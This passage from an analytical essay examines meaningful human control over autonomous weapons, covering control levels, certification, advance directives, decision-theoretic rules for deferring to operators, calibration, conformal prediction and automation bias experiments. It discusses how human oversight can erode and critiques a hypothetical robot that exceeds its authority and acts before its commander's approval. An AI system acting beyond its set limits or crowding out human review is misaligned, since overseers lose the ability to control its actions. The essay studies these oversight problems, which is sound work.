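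The guidelines rest on the distinction between automatic and deliberative reasoning, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. Automatic reasoning is fast and handles routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. Deliberative reasoning, which people use for matters such as a diplomatic decision, is slow and needs attention and memory, so stress or time pressure easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and overriding it takes effort.

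Sharkey thinks it is dangerous for people to rely on automatic reasoning in targeting. They settle on one reading of an ambiguous scene and stop doubting it. They invent causes and intentions, so they may see men loading rakes onto a truck and conclude that the men are loading rifles. They tend to believe what they have just heard, including a computer's suggestion. They also overlook evidence that isn't in front of them, so they may mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter because they haven't checked the surroundings and seen the wolf hunting his goats.

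Sharkey then judges five levels of control by whether they allow deliberation. The middle column of the table below gives the nearest equivalents on the ten-level scale.

| Sharkey's level | Nearest of the ten levels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Ideal |
| 2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | 2–3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
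| 3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it | 4–5 | Unacceptable |
| 4. A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | 6 | Unacceptable |
| 5. A program selects a target and attacks with no person involved | 7–10 | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, in which a person approves a target the computer suggests, even though this is what most people mean by a human in the loop. His reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. The guidelines cite an experiment by Cummings in which people supervising Tomahawk missiles became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. An operator who sees only one suggestion has nothing to compare it with, and the easiest response is to agree.

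Sharkey considers a veto worse because the time limit pushes the operator further towards automatic reasoning, and the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it, even if the operator is unsure, distracted or injured. Sharkey argues that this undermines the presumptions in international humanitarian law that protect civilians, and cites as an example the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in Iraq.

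Sharkey is right that a human's approval of a computer's suggestion may be worth very little, but the line between levels 2 and 3 seems too sharp. Time and independent evidence probably matter more than the number of options on the screen. An operator with an hour and separate imagery can examine a single suggestion thoroughly, while one who must choose from six targets in ten seconds will probably take the first. Sharkey more or less concedes this when he warns that people may accept the top entry in a ranked list.

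Sharkey and Cummings also disagree about experts' fast and frugal decisions, which Cummings values and Sharkey considers the main danger. Both could be right about different officers, so a commander who wants to rely on one officer's quick judgment needs some record of how often it has been correct.

### What makes control "meaningful"

The levels are one attempt to define meaningful human control, the disputed requirement that people understand and influence an attack enough to be responsible for it. The British organisation Article 36 put the phrase at the centre of the debate from 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* that governments liked it because it is easy to understand, can be interpreted in different ways, and lets diplomats stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins. Because the phrase is vague, governments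 can also endorse it while disagreeing about almost any particular weapon.

Sharkey defines meaningful human control strictly. At the time of the attack, the commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area and able to notice and react to any changes since planning. The person must also take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to consider the target's importance and the likely harm to others, and have a way to call the attack off quickly.

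Plenty of ordinary warfare doesn't meet Sharkey's conditions for meaningful human control. A crew firing unguided artillery at a position several kilometres away seldom has full awareness of that position and can't call back a shell. Either much of conventional war lacks meaningful human control, or the conditions describe an ideal that commanders should get as close to as they can. The second reading is more plausible, but it doesn't specify how close they must get.

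Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, think no single answer to that question can work for every weapon. They criticise the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control when planning an attack, as too permissive for weapons that look for targets after launch. They also object to a strict rule for all weapons, because it could outlaw defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, Germany's MANTIS and the American Phalanx gun, whose lawfulness nobody had seriously disputed.

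Amoroso and Tamburrini begin instead with three duties that people must keep whatever the weapon:

- **Fail-safe.** A person must be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm to them.
- **Accountability.** Somebody must be in a position to answer for the attack in law. Criminal courts generally need proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a commander could plead that nobody foresaw what the machine would do.
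- **Moral agency.** A person, and not a machine, must take decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

Some of the duties depend on the machine's accuracy more than others. If machines became much better than people at telling soldiers from civilians, the case for a human fail-safe would weaken, although a person might still catch a machine's stranger mistakes. The moral agency duty would remain even if the machine never erred, because it concerns who decides. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that leaving the decision to a machine denies the people under attack any appeal to the humanity they share with the attacker. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths will find this unconvincing, and better test results won't settle the disagreement.

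### Rules that set the level by mission, place and weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose if–then rules to put the duties into practice. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for (attack or defence, a planned target or one that turns up, people or objects), where it will operate, and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which they take from Sharkey with small changes. At their fourth level, for example, a supervisor can override the weapon's choices and abort an attack.

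The default is one of the two highest levels, at which a person picks the target, unless states agree on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini set the default this high largely because commanders can't be sure what an autonomous weapon will do. Conditions change in ways its designers did not predict, enemy machines interact with it, and systems based on machine learning sometimes make mistakes that a person would easily notice and avoid. Loitering, learned decision-making and operating in a swarm all make a weapon harder to predict, so each is a reason for more human control.

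They suggest several exceptions. Approval of a single target is enough for a planned strike, because people have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It can also be enough on the high seas or in a desert, if a person confirms there are no civilians. A supervisor with a veto may be enough for a weapon that defends an occupied site or vehicle. They permit no exceptions for a weapon that chooses and attacks targets without further human involvement.

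An anti-missile gun defends a crewed warship. Its intended targets are missiles with nobody on board, it operates at sea, and it neither loiters nor learns. The rules would probably allow it to fire automatically while a sailor supervises and can veto its fire.

That veto can't achieve much, though. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds. A sailor can press a button in that time, but can't investigate whether the object on the screen is really a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge the problem in a note and suggest that such defences may need special rules and better displays, for example colours that show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. The more important human decision probably comes earlier, when the captain switches the gun to automatic after checking that no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. The gun is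 acceptable mostly because it is rarely aimed at a person.

Read literally, Sharkey's guidelines rule out the gun, because it is never acceptable under them for a person to have only a short time to veto an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal would also rule it out until states had agreed on the exception. A navy is unlikely to leave its crews undefended in the meantime, so the proposal depends on early agreement about such weapons.

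A drone that searches a town for enemy vehicles and can attack them is an offensive weapon. Its targets have people inside, and commanders don't know in advance which vehicles it will find. There are civilians throughout the town. The drone loiters, and its recognition software was probably built with machine learning. Each of these facts is a reason to keep the default, so an operator has to pick each target from the live picture or from a list of alternatives.

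An operator who picks a target from a list needs to know why each vehicle is on it, so Amoroso and Tamburrini also require training in the weapon's limits and software that can explain its suggestions in terms a person understands. In 2019 they thought that machine-learning systems mostly could not give such explanations, and concluded that weapons that fail this requirement are incompatible with meaningful control.

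If the enemy jams the drone's link, the operator can no longer choose a target, so under the default the drone may not attack, however useful the attack would have been. Militaries want autonomous drones partly for this situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept losing the attack. Anyone who rejects their rule for the town has to find a human decision other than the operator's choice of target.

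### Moving the human decision forward in time

In her 2019 article for Technology and Society, Cummings thought the most meaningful decision was the one made before launch about which targets to attack and under what conditions. She doubted that a person releasing a weapon from 4,000 miles away had meaningful control. She also doubted the value of a pilot's ability to abort an attack at the last moment, because the pilot is also flying the aircraft, watching for missiles and short of time. She proposed "meaningful human certification" in two layers.

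In the first layer of certification Cummings proposed, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it stays legitimate. In the second, the military and the manufacturer certify the weapon's design. They must show through rigorous testing that the weapon meets her standard of doing better than people, that it can respond to new events while following the rules of engagement, and that it has safeguards against hacking. Cummings also wanted the United States to stop indemnifying weapon manufacturers against accidents on the battlefield.

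Each layer guards against a different error. An accurate missile will destroy the wrong building if officials approve it, and one of the two mistaken American attacks on which Cummings bases her argument began in roughly that way. A weapon with poor recognition may hit the wrong vehicle even when officials have approved the right one. Cummings judged that in 2019 the Tomahawk passed the design test for fixed, well-mapped targets and that no weapon using machine-learning vision passed it for moving ones. She also wrote that engineers did not know how to predict when a vision system would misidentify something. That problem makes the design layer hard to carry out even if average performance has improved a great deal.

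In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) starts from the same distinction between quick and deliberate thinking as Sharkey, while noting that the brain may not divide so neatly. Sharkey concludes that weapons must wait for people to deliberate, but Devitt asks whether people could do much more of the deliberating beforehand and write down the result in an "advance control directive".

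Devitt models the control directive on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A control directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. Commanders would prepare it with lawyers and technical experts, using simulations that run at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and speeding up an undersea patrol that lasts months. Devitt argues that any justified weapon should have such a directive, but doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified.

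The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander mostly accepts risks to other people, who haven't consented. Devitt replies that the commander does face some risk, including legal responsibility and the psychological injury that can follow from causing wrongful deaths. That risk gives the commander a reason to write the directive carefully, but it doesn't give people near the target the protection that consent gives a patient.

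*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command, a Prussian tradition that many Western armies have adopted. In mission command, a commander explains the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. A machine would receive this "commander's intent" and act on its own initiative within set bounds. The commander would rely on the machine to interpret a stated goal, rather than writing out many branches in advance as Devitt's commander does.

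Hepworth and colleagues have two main objections to meaningful human control. An enemy can jam a weapon that needs a constant link, and requiring a person to approve each step cancels the advantage of a fast machine. They note that the United Nations expert group has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They also reject the idea of an accountability gap, because a chain of people always decides to deploy a machine. That is true, but it only partly answers Amoroso and Tamburrini, who worry that a court might find that none of those people had a guilty state of mind.

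An army can rely on mission command because its officers share training, experience and trust. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines, which can't trust anyone. Robert Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" on whether machines could meet four other principles: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", two of them with qualifications. They base this largely on a fictional story in which a robot succeeds, so the revision shows what such a robot would have to do but provides no evidence that one can do it.

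### When the situation changes after approval

Suppose a commander approves an attack on a rocket launcher parked beside an empty warehouse at the edge of a town. The weapon takes 15 minutes to arrive. During the flight, a bus full of evacuees breaks down next to the launcher.

Under Sharkey's conditions, the operator is still watching and can call off the attack if the camera shows the bus, the operator recognises it, and the link works. If the enemy jams the link, the conditions are no longer met and the weapon should break off. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules probably lead to the same result, because a planned strike still needs an operator to confirm that nothing important has changed. The ten-level scale does not settle the case, because a person who chose the target 15 minutes ago and one who chose it 15 seconds ago can be at the same level.

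With Cummings's certification, the result depends on both layers. The official who approved the launcher might have required that no civilians be within 200 metres. The weapon must then detect the bus, recognise that it probably holds civilians, and break off the attack. Cummings's hopeful example in Technology and Society is a future weapon that detects a child in the last seconds and diverts to a less harmful place, which a person could not do in time. So for very late changes, a good enough machine might protect civilians better than a human supervisor. But a weapon can do better than people on average and still miss this bus, especially if nobody tested it on buses stopped beside launchers.

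A weapon with Devitt's directive compares what its sensors detect with the baseline and scenarios in the directive. It holds fire if civilians arrive and the directive covers that, but it may continue its attack if the launcher's crew hang a white sheet from the cab and the directive doesn't cover that. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that similar planning in medicine, through advance care directives, doesn't improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations cover enough possibilities. Devitt also cites the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to a British disaster.

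Devitt answers that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a narrow set of permitted actions and can't change their minds. That makes a directive easier to enforce, but changing one's mind is the right response to the white sheet. Devitt also says that autonomous systems need to be agile when plans fail, but doesn't fully explain how a system can be agile if it may take only authorised actions.

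Hepworth and colleagues allow their machine the freedom that Devitt would deny it, and their example shows the danger. A robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to surgery has been told by its commander to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust threatens to reveal its position, the robot slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The robot sends a message, detects that the message has not arrived, and takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out while the detour is under way and approves it.

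Hepworth and colleagues present this as competent initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is, because waiting by the tree could have killed the soldier and the commander could still have ordered the robot back. If the robot were a weapon that had exceeded its limits to attack the launcher, approval after the explosion would give the commander no control over the attack. The decision also looks safer in the story than it was, because the robot guessed the commander's wishes correctly. A commander who had closed that side route an hour earlier because of mines would have objected.

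A decision that people make in advance can allow for a change only if somebody foresaw that kind of change and the machine can detect it. Better sensors and software help the machine detect changes, and more careful planning helps people foresee them, though Devitt's medical evidence suggests that planning helps less than planners expect. A machine that interprets its commander's intent might handle some changes that nobody foresaw, but in those cases its judgment replaces the human decision.

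Live control has a smaller version of the same problem, because every weapon takes some time to arrive. The risk depends on how much can change between the last human decision and the impact. A bridge will stay where it is, although somebody may be crossing it. A mobile launcher can drive away in minutes, and people can walk up to it in seconds. Commanders can reduce the risk by giving each approval an expiry time and a small area, so that the weapon must get new approval or break off once it passes either limit. None of the three proposals for deciding in advance makes such an expiry central, though a commander could add one to any of them.

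The right default when nobody answers depends on the mission. If the weapon breaks off its attack on the launcher, the commander can usually order another strike later. If the gun on the warship holds fire, the navy could lose the ship.

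## When should the machine hand the decision to a person? The mathematics

A weapon that finds a possible target and still has a link to its operator can strike, hold fire or hand the decision to the operator, which computer scientists call deferral. Deferring every case would exhaust the operator and let some targets escape, but a weapon that never deferred would effectively have no operator. Decision theory offers a simple way to choose among the three options, which is to estimate the average loss from each and take the one with the smallest.

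### What each option costs

Let p be the machine's probability that the target is a genuine threat, L the loss from a wrongful strike, and M the loss from sparing a real threat. A strike is a mistake only if the target is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. Holding fire is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its expected loss is pM. Asking a person has an expected loss of h + d, where h is the expected loss from the person's decision and d is the loss from the delay. The machine picks the option with the smallest expected loss.

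Suppose first that the enemy has jammed the link, so there is nobody to ask. The machine should then strike only if p exceeds L/(L + M). With invented numbers, which this section uses throughout its examples, let L be 100 and M be 10. The machine needs a p above 0.91. For a gun defending a warship, sparing a real missile might cost 1,000, and the threshold falls to 0.09. This is why a weapon attacking a parked rocket launcher should usually hold fire when nobody answers, while the gun should usually shoot. (L isn't really fixed for the gun, though. Hitting an airliner is far worse than hitting a stray drone, so the navy has to consider what the gun might hit by mistake as well as how often.)

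With the link to the attacking weapon restored, suppose that h is 2. This is the expected loss, at any value of p, from an operator who strikes one harmless object in 50 and spares one real threat in five, since 100/50 and 10/5 are both 2. If d is 1, the expected loss from handing the decision to the operator is 3. Holding has a lower expected loss when p is below 0.30, and striking does when p is above 0.97, so the machine hands over the decision between those values. If the target is about to disappear and the loss from delay is 6, the expected loss from handing over the decision rises to 8, and the machine does so only when p is between 0.80 and 0.92.

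| p | Cost of striking | Cost of holding | Choice if asking costs 3 | Choice if asking costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 1 | Hold | Hold |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | Ask | Hold |
| 0.85 | 15 | 8.5 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | Ask | Strike |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.9 | Strike | Strike |

In general, the machine hands the decision to a person when p lies between (h + d)/M and 1 − (h + d)/L. These limits move closer together as h + d, the expected loss from handing over the decision, increases. They meet when h + d equals LM/(L + M), which is about 9.1 here. This is the largest expected loss from letting the machine decide alone, so when h + d is above it, the machine always decides alone.

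Time pressure alone can therefore remove the human from the decision. If d rises to 7.5, the operator's answers still carry an average loss of only 2, far less than the machine's 9.1 in the most doubtful cases, but the delay brings the total loss from asking to 9.5. In practice haste probably raises h as well, because people make more mistakes when rushed, and then the machine stops asking even sooner. Military planners have to expect such conditions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous system may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene.

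*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived a version of this rule before the debate about autonomous weapons, for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing below a lower threshold, asked the user between that and an upper threshold, and opened the calendar above the upper one. Horvitz observed that a hurried user loses more from inaction, which lowers the threshold for acting. An urgent threat lowers a weapon's threshold in the same way, but a mistaken attack, unlike opening an unwanted calendar, cannot be undone.

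The rule also assumes that the operator adds something to the decision. If the operator sees only the machine's recommendation and always agrees, h equals the machine's own expected loss, and asking only adds delay. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) modelled a weapon that detects, classifies and engages targets with some human involvement. They used information theory to measure how much the human contributes to the outcome, and found that the contribution is often small even when the human has major functions. Their model assumes that neither the human nor the machine changes over time, so its exact figures deserve less weight than this general finding.

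### When the machine's probability is wrong

The calculations above assume that p is calibrated, meaning that the machine's reported confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated machine reports 0.98 for each of 100 objects, about 98 of them are real threats.

Suppose the machine enters an unfamiliar scene, where it reports a confidence of 0.98 but is right only 80 per cent of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 2 for striking and 3 for asking, so it strikes. The true expected loss is 20 for striking, 8 for holding and 3 for asking, so the machine has chosen the worst of the three options. It would have asked if it had reported a confidence of 0.80.

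This can happen even when the scene looks ordinary. For example, recognition software might flag 95 per cent of military trucks and 5 per cent of civilian ones. Engineers test it on equal numbers of each, find that 95 per cent of the flagged trucks are military, and set it to report a 0.95 probability that any flagged truck is military. The drone then flies over a town where only one truck in 100 is military. Out of 10,000 trucks, the software correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so a flagged truck is military only 16 per cent of the time. If asking a person carries a loss of 8, the machine strikes because it calculates an expected loss of only 5, when the real expected loss is 84. The error comes from the change in the mix of trucks, since the software still flags each kind at the same rate as in the test.

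A useful machine has to be calibrated and also give different probabilities to different objects. If nine in ten objects in an area are threats, a machine that reports a 0.9 probability of threat for every object is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the threats from the rest. Current AI models are often overconfident, so a designer can't assume they are calibrated.

### Chance and ignorance

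A machine may assign a probability of 0.5 that a van carries weapons for two different reasons. Its training data may include many vans of that type, half of them carrying weapons, or it may include none. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, aleatoric, and the second, which comes from ignorance in the model, epistemic. More training can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but reducing aleatoric uncertainty takes a new observation, such as a look inside the van.

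One way to tell chance from ignorance is to train several models (an ensemble) on the same task and compare their predictions. If every model outputs a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty is chance. If half output 0.99 and half output 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement reveals ignorance. Entropy, a measure of unpredictability, can quantify both parts. The entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a term for disagreement. The total is 1 bit in both cases, but disagreement accounts for none of it when every model outputs 0.5 and about 0.92 bits when the models split between 0.99 and 0.01.

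Models can agree even when none of them has learned what it needs to classify an input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model learns the features that separate the categories in its training data, but training doesn't require it to learn what separates those categories from everything else. A model trained only to tell trucks from cars may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the relevant features. Software trained to tell tanks from lorries could likewise misclassify a combine harvester with high confidence.

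Li and colleagues measured how often unfamiliar images get past the alarm in 14 image-recognition models. When they set the alarm so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed, on average more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images passed too. They also argue that the disagreement signal weakens as models are trained on more familiar data, because the models become more confident on all inputs. Adding a category for "anything else" helped only when the new objects resembled the examples in it. A model trained with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" handled bottles and cans well but did badly on hamsters and mice.

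More recent tests favor ensembles. In *probly* (2026), ensembles and several related methods clearly beat a single model at flagging unfamiliar images, though evidential models, which are meant to estimate their own uncertainty with just one network, were among the worst. This is consistent with the earlier results, because a method can beat a single model and still miss many unfamiliar images. A weapon designer should probably use an ensemble and treat disagreement among its models as a reason to ask a person, but agreement is much weaker evidence that striking is safe.

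### The reject option and learning to defer

In 1970 Chow, a computer scientist who worked on machines that read printed characters, worked out the trade-off between errors and refusals when a machine can decline to answer. His reject option is the deferral rule with all errors treated as equally bad. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a refusal as a loss of 0.1, the machine refuses whenever its best answer has a probability below 0.9. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of refusals.

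That guarantee requires the machine to know the true probabilities, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that these are usually unknown in real problems. It also cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule does badly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors and proposed a separate threshold for each category. Separate thresholds make sense for weapons too, since a commander would want to be much surer that a target isn't an ambulance than that it isn't a supply lorry.

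The reject option hands over a case when the software's confidence falls below a threshold, regardless of how accurate the operator is. If the threshold is 90 per cent and the software is 70 per cent confident in its identification of a vehicle at night, the picture goes to an operator, even if that operator is right about such pictures only 60 per cent of the time. Learning to defer avoids this by training the software for a particular expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the rule that the software should hand over a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software's best answer.

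To train such a system, engineers need past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. The network has one output for each category and an extra one for deferring. Training raises the score of the correct category, and raises the score for deferring whenever the expert was right. In use, the system follows the option with the highest score. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this divides cases between the network and the expert in the way that produces the fewest total errors.

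The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones and that the expert's accuracy on a given type of case stays the same. It also counts all errors equally, so a weapon designer would have to put L and M back in. The training data may be the biggest obstacle, because a strike provides no correct answer to train on if nobody learns its outcome.

Mou and colleagues note that an expert with information the machine lacks can beat even the best possible classifier, so an operator with a separate source of information may be worth asking however good the software gets.

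### Experts who get tired

People's accuracy varies over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from about 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent by late morning.

To see how this affects deferral, they simulated experts whose accuracy changed as real people's did when labelling pictures. They compared ordinary learning to defer with a version that learns how the expert's accuracy changes and tracks the expert's recent record. When the expert's accuracy fell sharply partway through the session, the ordinary system got 90.4 per cent of the pictures right and the new version got 93.7 per cent. With two steadier experts, the gains were about two points and one point. Replaying the real people's answers gave similar results, although each person had supplied only 200 answers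 and the smallest gain could have been chance.

The new version takes cases away from a tired expert, and Mou and colleagues warn that this reduces human oversight if the machine is making the mistakes. It can also measure the expert's accuracy only on the cases it hands over, so if it hands over very few, it may not detect that the expert has recovered. An operator who makes a few bad decisions in the morning could see very few targets in the afternoon, without anyone having ordered the change.

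Deferring to people can also tire them. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated experts who tire a little with every question. In the hardest test, the expert's accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to below 50 per cent within 80 steps. They scored each system by its accuracy averaged over different divisions of the work between AI and human. Four standard methods scored 73 to 79 per cent with a steady expert and 64 to 67 per cent with the rapidly tiring one. Their own method, which counts the questions it asks the expert, fell less, from 80 to 72 per cent. Real operators may tire more slowly, but their method still outperformed the others when they used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings.

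The deferral rule should account for fatigue, because each question makes later answers worse. Suppose one question raises h by 0.05 for each of the next 40 questions. That raises the cost of asking by 2, from 3 to 5, so the machine should ask only between 0.50 and 0.95. A weapon designed without this adjustment will ask too much early in a shift and get poor answers later. Operators may also be busy or out of contact, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that must adapt as their experts' accuracy and availability change.

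### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, such as "tank" or "tank or tractor", instead of a single answer. Engineers set aside labelled examples not used for training and score how badly each one's true label fits the model's output. They then set a limit that about 90 per cent of these scores fall within. For a new object, the software lists every label whose score is within that limit. A natural deferral rule is to let the machine decide when the set contains one label and hand the decision to a person when it contains several.

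The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90 per cent of the sets contain the right label, even if the model's probabilities are poor. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means new cases come from the same mix as the set-aside examples. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations of this assumption as all too common. They should be especially common in war, where the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage on purpose.

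Even when the assumption holds, the 90 per cent is an average over all cases. In a town with 95 lorries for every five ambulances, the software could include the right label for every lorry, miss it for every ambulance, and still exceed its target. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) confirms that the guarantee doesn't cover individual categories and can fail if the mix of categories changes. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a mixture of 90 per cent ordinary images and 10 per cent from outside the model's usual conditions. Standard methods reached 90 per cent overall but fell short on the images where the model was unreliable, which a person most needs to see.

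A sudden change in conditions can do much more damage. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020. Lee set their 90 per cent limits using data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on data from after July 2020. The share of sets containing the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another. Standard tests for changes in the data detected a change on all eight tasks, so they couldn't identify the ones that would fail. On the worst tasks, the models' confidence rose as they failed.

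Lee found that models relying heavily on a single feature tended to fail worst. This warning sign worked for models built from decision trees in sequence but much less well for neural networks, the usual basis of image recognition. The models made business forecasts, so the size of their failures does not show how badly a weapon would fail. The failures still make it hard to trust a coverage guarantee that engineers have checked only under earlier conditions.

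An adaptive method that Lee tried restored the overall coverage but made the sets much less informative. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) also reduced the loss of coverage in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, but their sets were larger. If a drone's software returns "tank, tractor, bus or ambulance" for nearly every object, it sends nearly every object to the operator, who then gets tired. Protecting a weapon against unfamiliar scenes can therefore bring back the overload problem.

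### Can a calculation settle who may kill?

A machine following the deferral rule will sometimes kill somebody, and many people think no calculation can justify this. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, asks whether it is ever desirable for a machine to decide if a human lives or dies. Amoroso and Tamburrini's moral agency duty implies that it isn't, so in their view striking should not be among the machine's options.

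*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre, who served in a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers didn't shoot her, but an autonomous weapon might have, perhaps legally. A more accurate p wouldn't have protected her, because she really was helping the enemy. Someone who favours the rule could add a term that counts killing a child as a huge loss whatever she is doing. The soldiers needed no such term, but a programmer would have to think of it before launch.

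Devitt suggests a compromise in which a drone could act on probabilities when it navigates or classifies what it sees, but would need knowledge and appropriate human input before using lethal force. Knowledge here means a belief that is true because a reliable process produced it, not by luck. A drone that normally combines its own recognition software with an operator and other intelligence might have to withdraw if it lost contact and had only its camera, even if its confidence was high. This is a sensible protection against bad calibration, though someone still has to decide how reliable the process must be. Devitt also expects people to demand far more competence from a machine than from a human operator, because one error can repeat across thousands of copies. The simple deferral rule doesn't account for repeated errors because it treats each strike separately.

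The usual reply to the moral objection is that any fixed human role also sets a threshold, even if nobody writes it down. Horvitz makes the general point that people who choose thresholds directly are implicitly assuming some set of costs. Suppose a government requires human approval for every strike, so the machine has to ask even when p is 0.999. If asking has a cost of 3, it is the choice with the lowest expected cost only if L is at least 3,000, or 300 times M. Militaries already use some explicit limits. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) takes the Non-combatant Casualty Value from American military practice to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. Other limits are implicit. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the American directive requires a weapon to seek further input or break off if it can't complete an engagement as its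 operator intended, and an engineer has to turn that requirement into a test the weapon can apply.

The reply is right that a government that requires approval accepts that some real threats will escape while the operator thinks. The government should be willing to say how many. But this doesn't show that the requirement is just a numerical penalty on wrongful strikes. A judge who refuses to convict anyone without a trial hasn't calculated what trials are worth. Similarly, a person can refuse to let machines kill without believing that a wrongful strike is 300 times worse than a missed threat.

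A drone that may only hold fire or ask still needs a threshold for choosing which objects to show its operator. It should ask when pM exceeds the loss from asking, h + d, which means when p is above 0.30 if that loss is 3 and above 0.80 if it is 8. If the threshold is too high, real threats will pass without anybody seeing them. A threshold that is too low will have the operator spend most of the shift looking at harmless objects such as tractors, and the operator may then be too tired to recognise a field gun when one appears.

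## Experiments on people who supervise weapons and targeting software

If a drone refers uncertain cases to an operator, the quality of those attack decisions depends on the operator's judgment. Psychologists and engineers have tested how people respond to advice from software, mostly in experiments with students and volunteers. Participants often accept wrong advice, but how often depends on who they are, what kind of help they get and how reliable that help usually is.

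### Two ways to trust a computer too much

Researchers who measure automation bias count two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act because the computer raised no alarm, such as overlooking a field gun that the software didn't flag. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as approving a strike on a visibly marked ambulance because the software labelled it a truck.

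In an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people watched simple gauges while doing a tracking task, and could check the computer's instructions against the gauges. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that 39 of 40 people made commission errors, but this count doesn't show how often they made them.

An automated aid that causes errors can still be worth having. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares people who did tasks with an automated aid to people who did the same tasks without one. The aid led to omission errors, but when it worked properly, people who had it were right 88.67 per cent of the time, against 83.68 per cent for people without it. If an aid adds five percentage points when it works and subtracts 40 (an invented figure) when it fails, it improves overall accuracy as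 long as it fails on fewer than one event in nine. This calculation is too simple for a weapon because it counts all errors equally, although the errors the aid adds may be wrongful strikes and the ones it removes may be missed targets.

### The Tomahawk experiment

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send when a new target appeared. Their participants were 64 University of Virginia undergraduates, who had about 90 minutes of training and had to pass a quiz.

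Each student solved two problems on paper by circling a missile in a table, while a classmate timed them. In one problem, the table showed only which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to redirect each. In the other, it also showed the computer's ranking of three candidates, marked with circles from white for a poor fit to black for the best. For half of the students, the computer's top choice was wrong because its formula could not take into account an intelligence report the students had.

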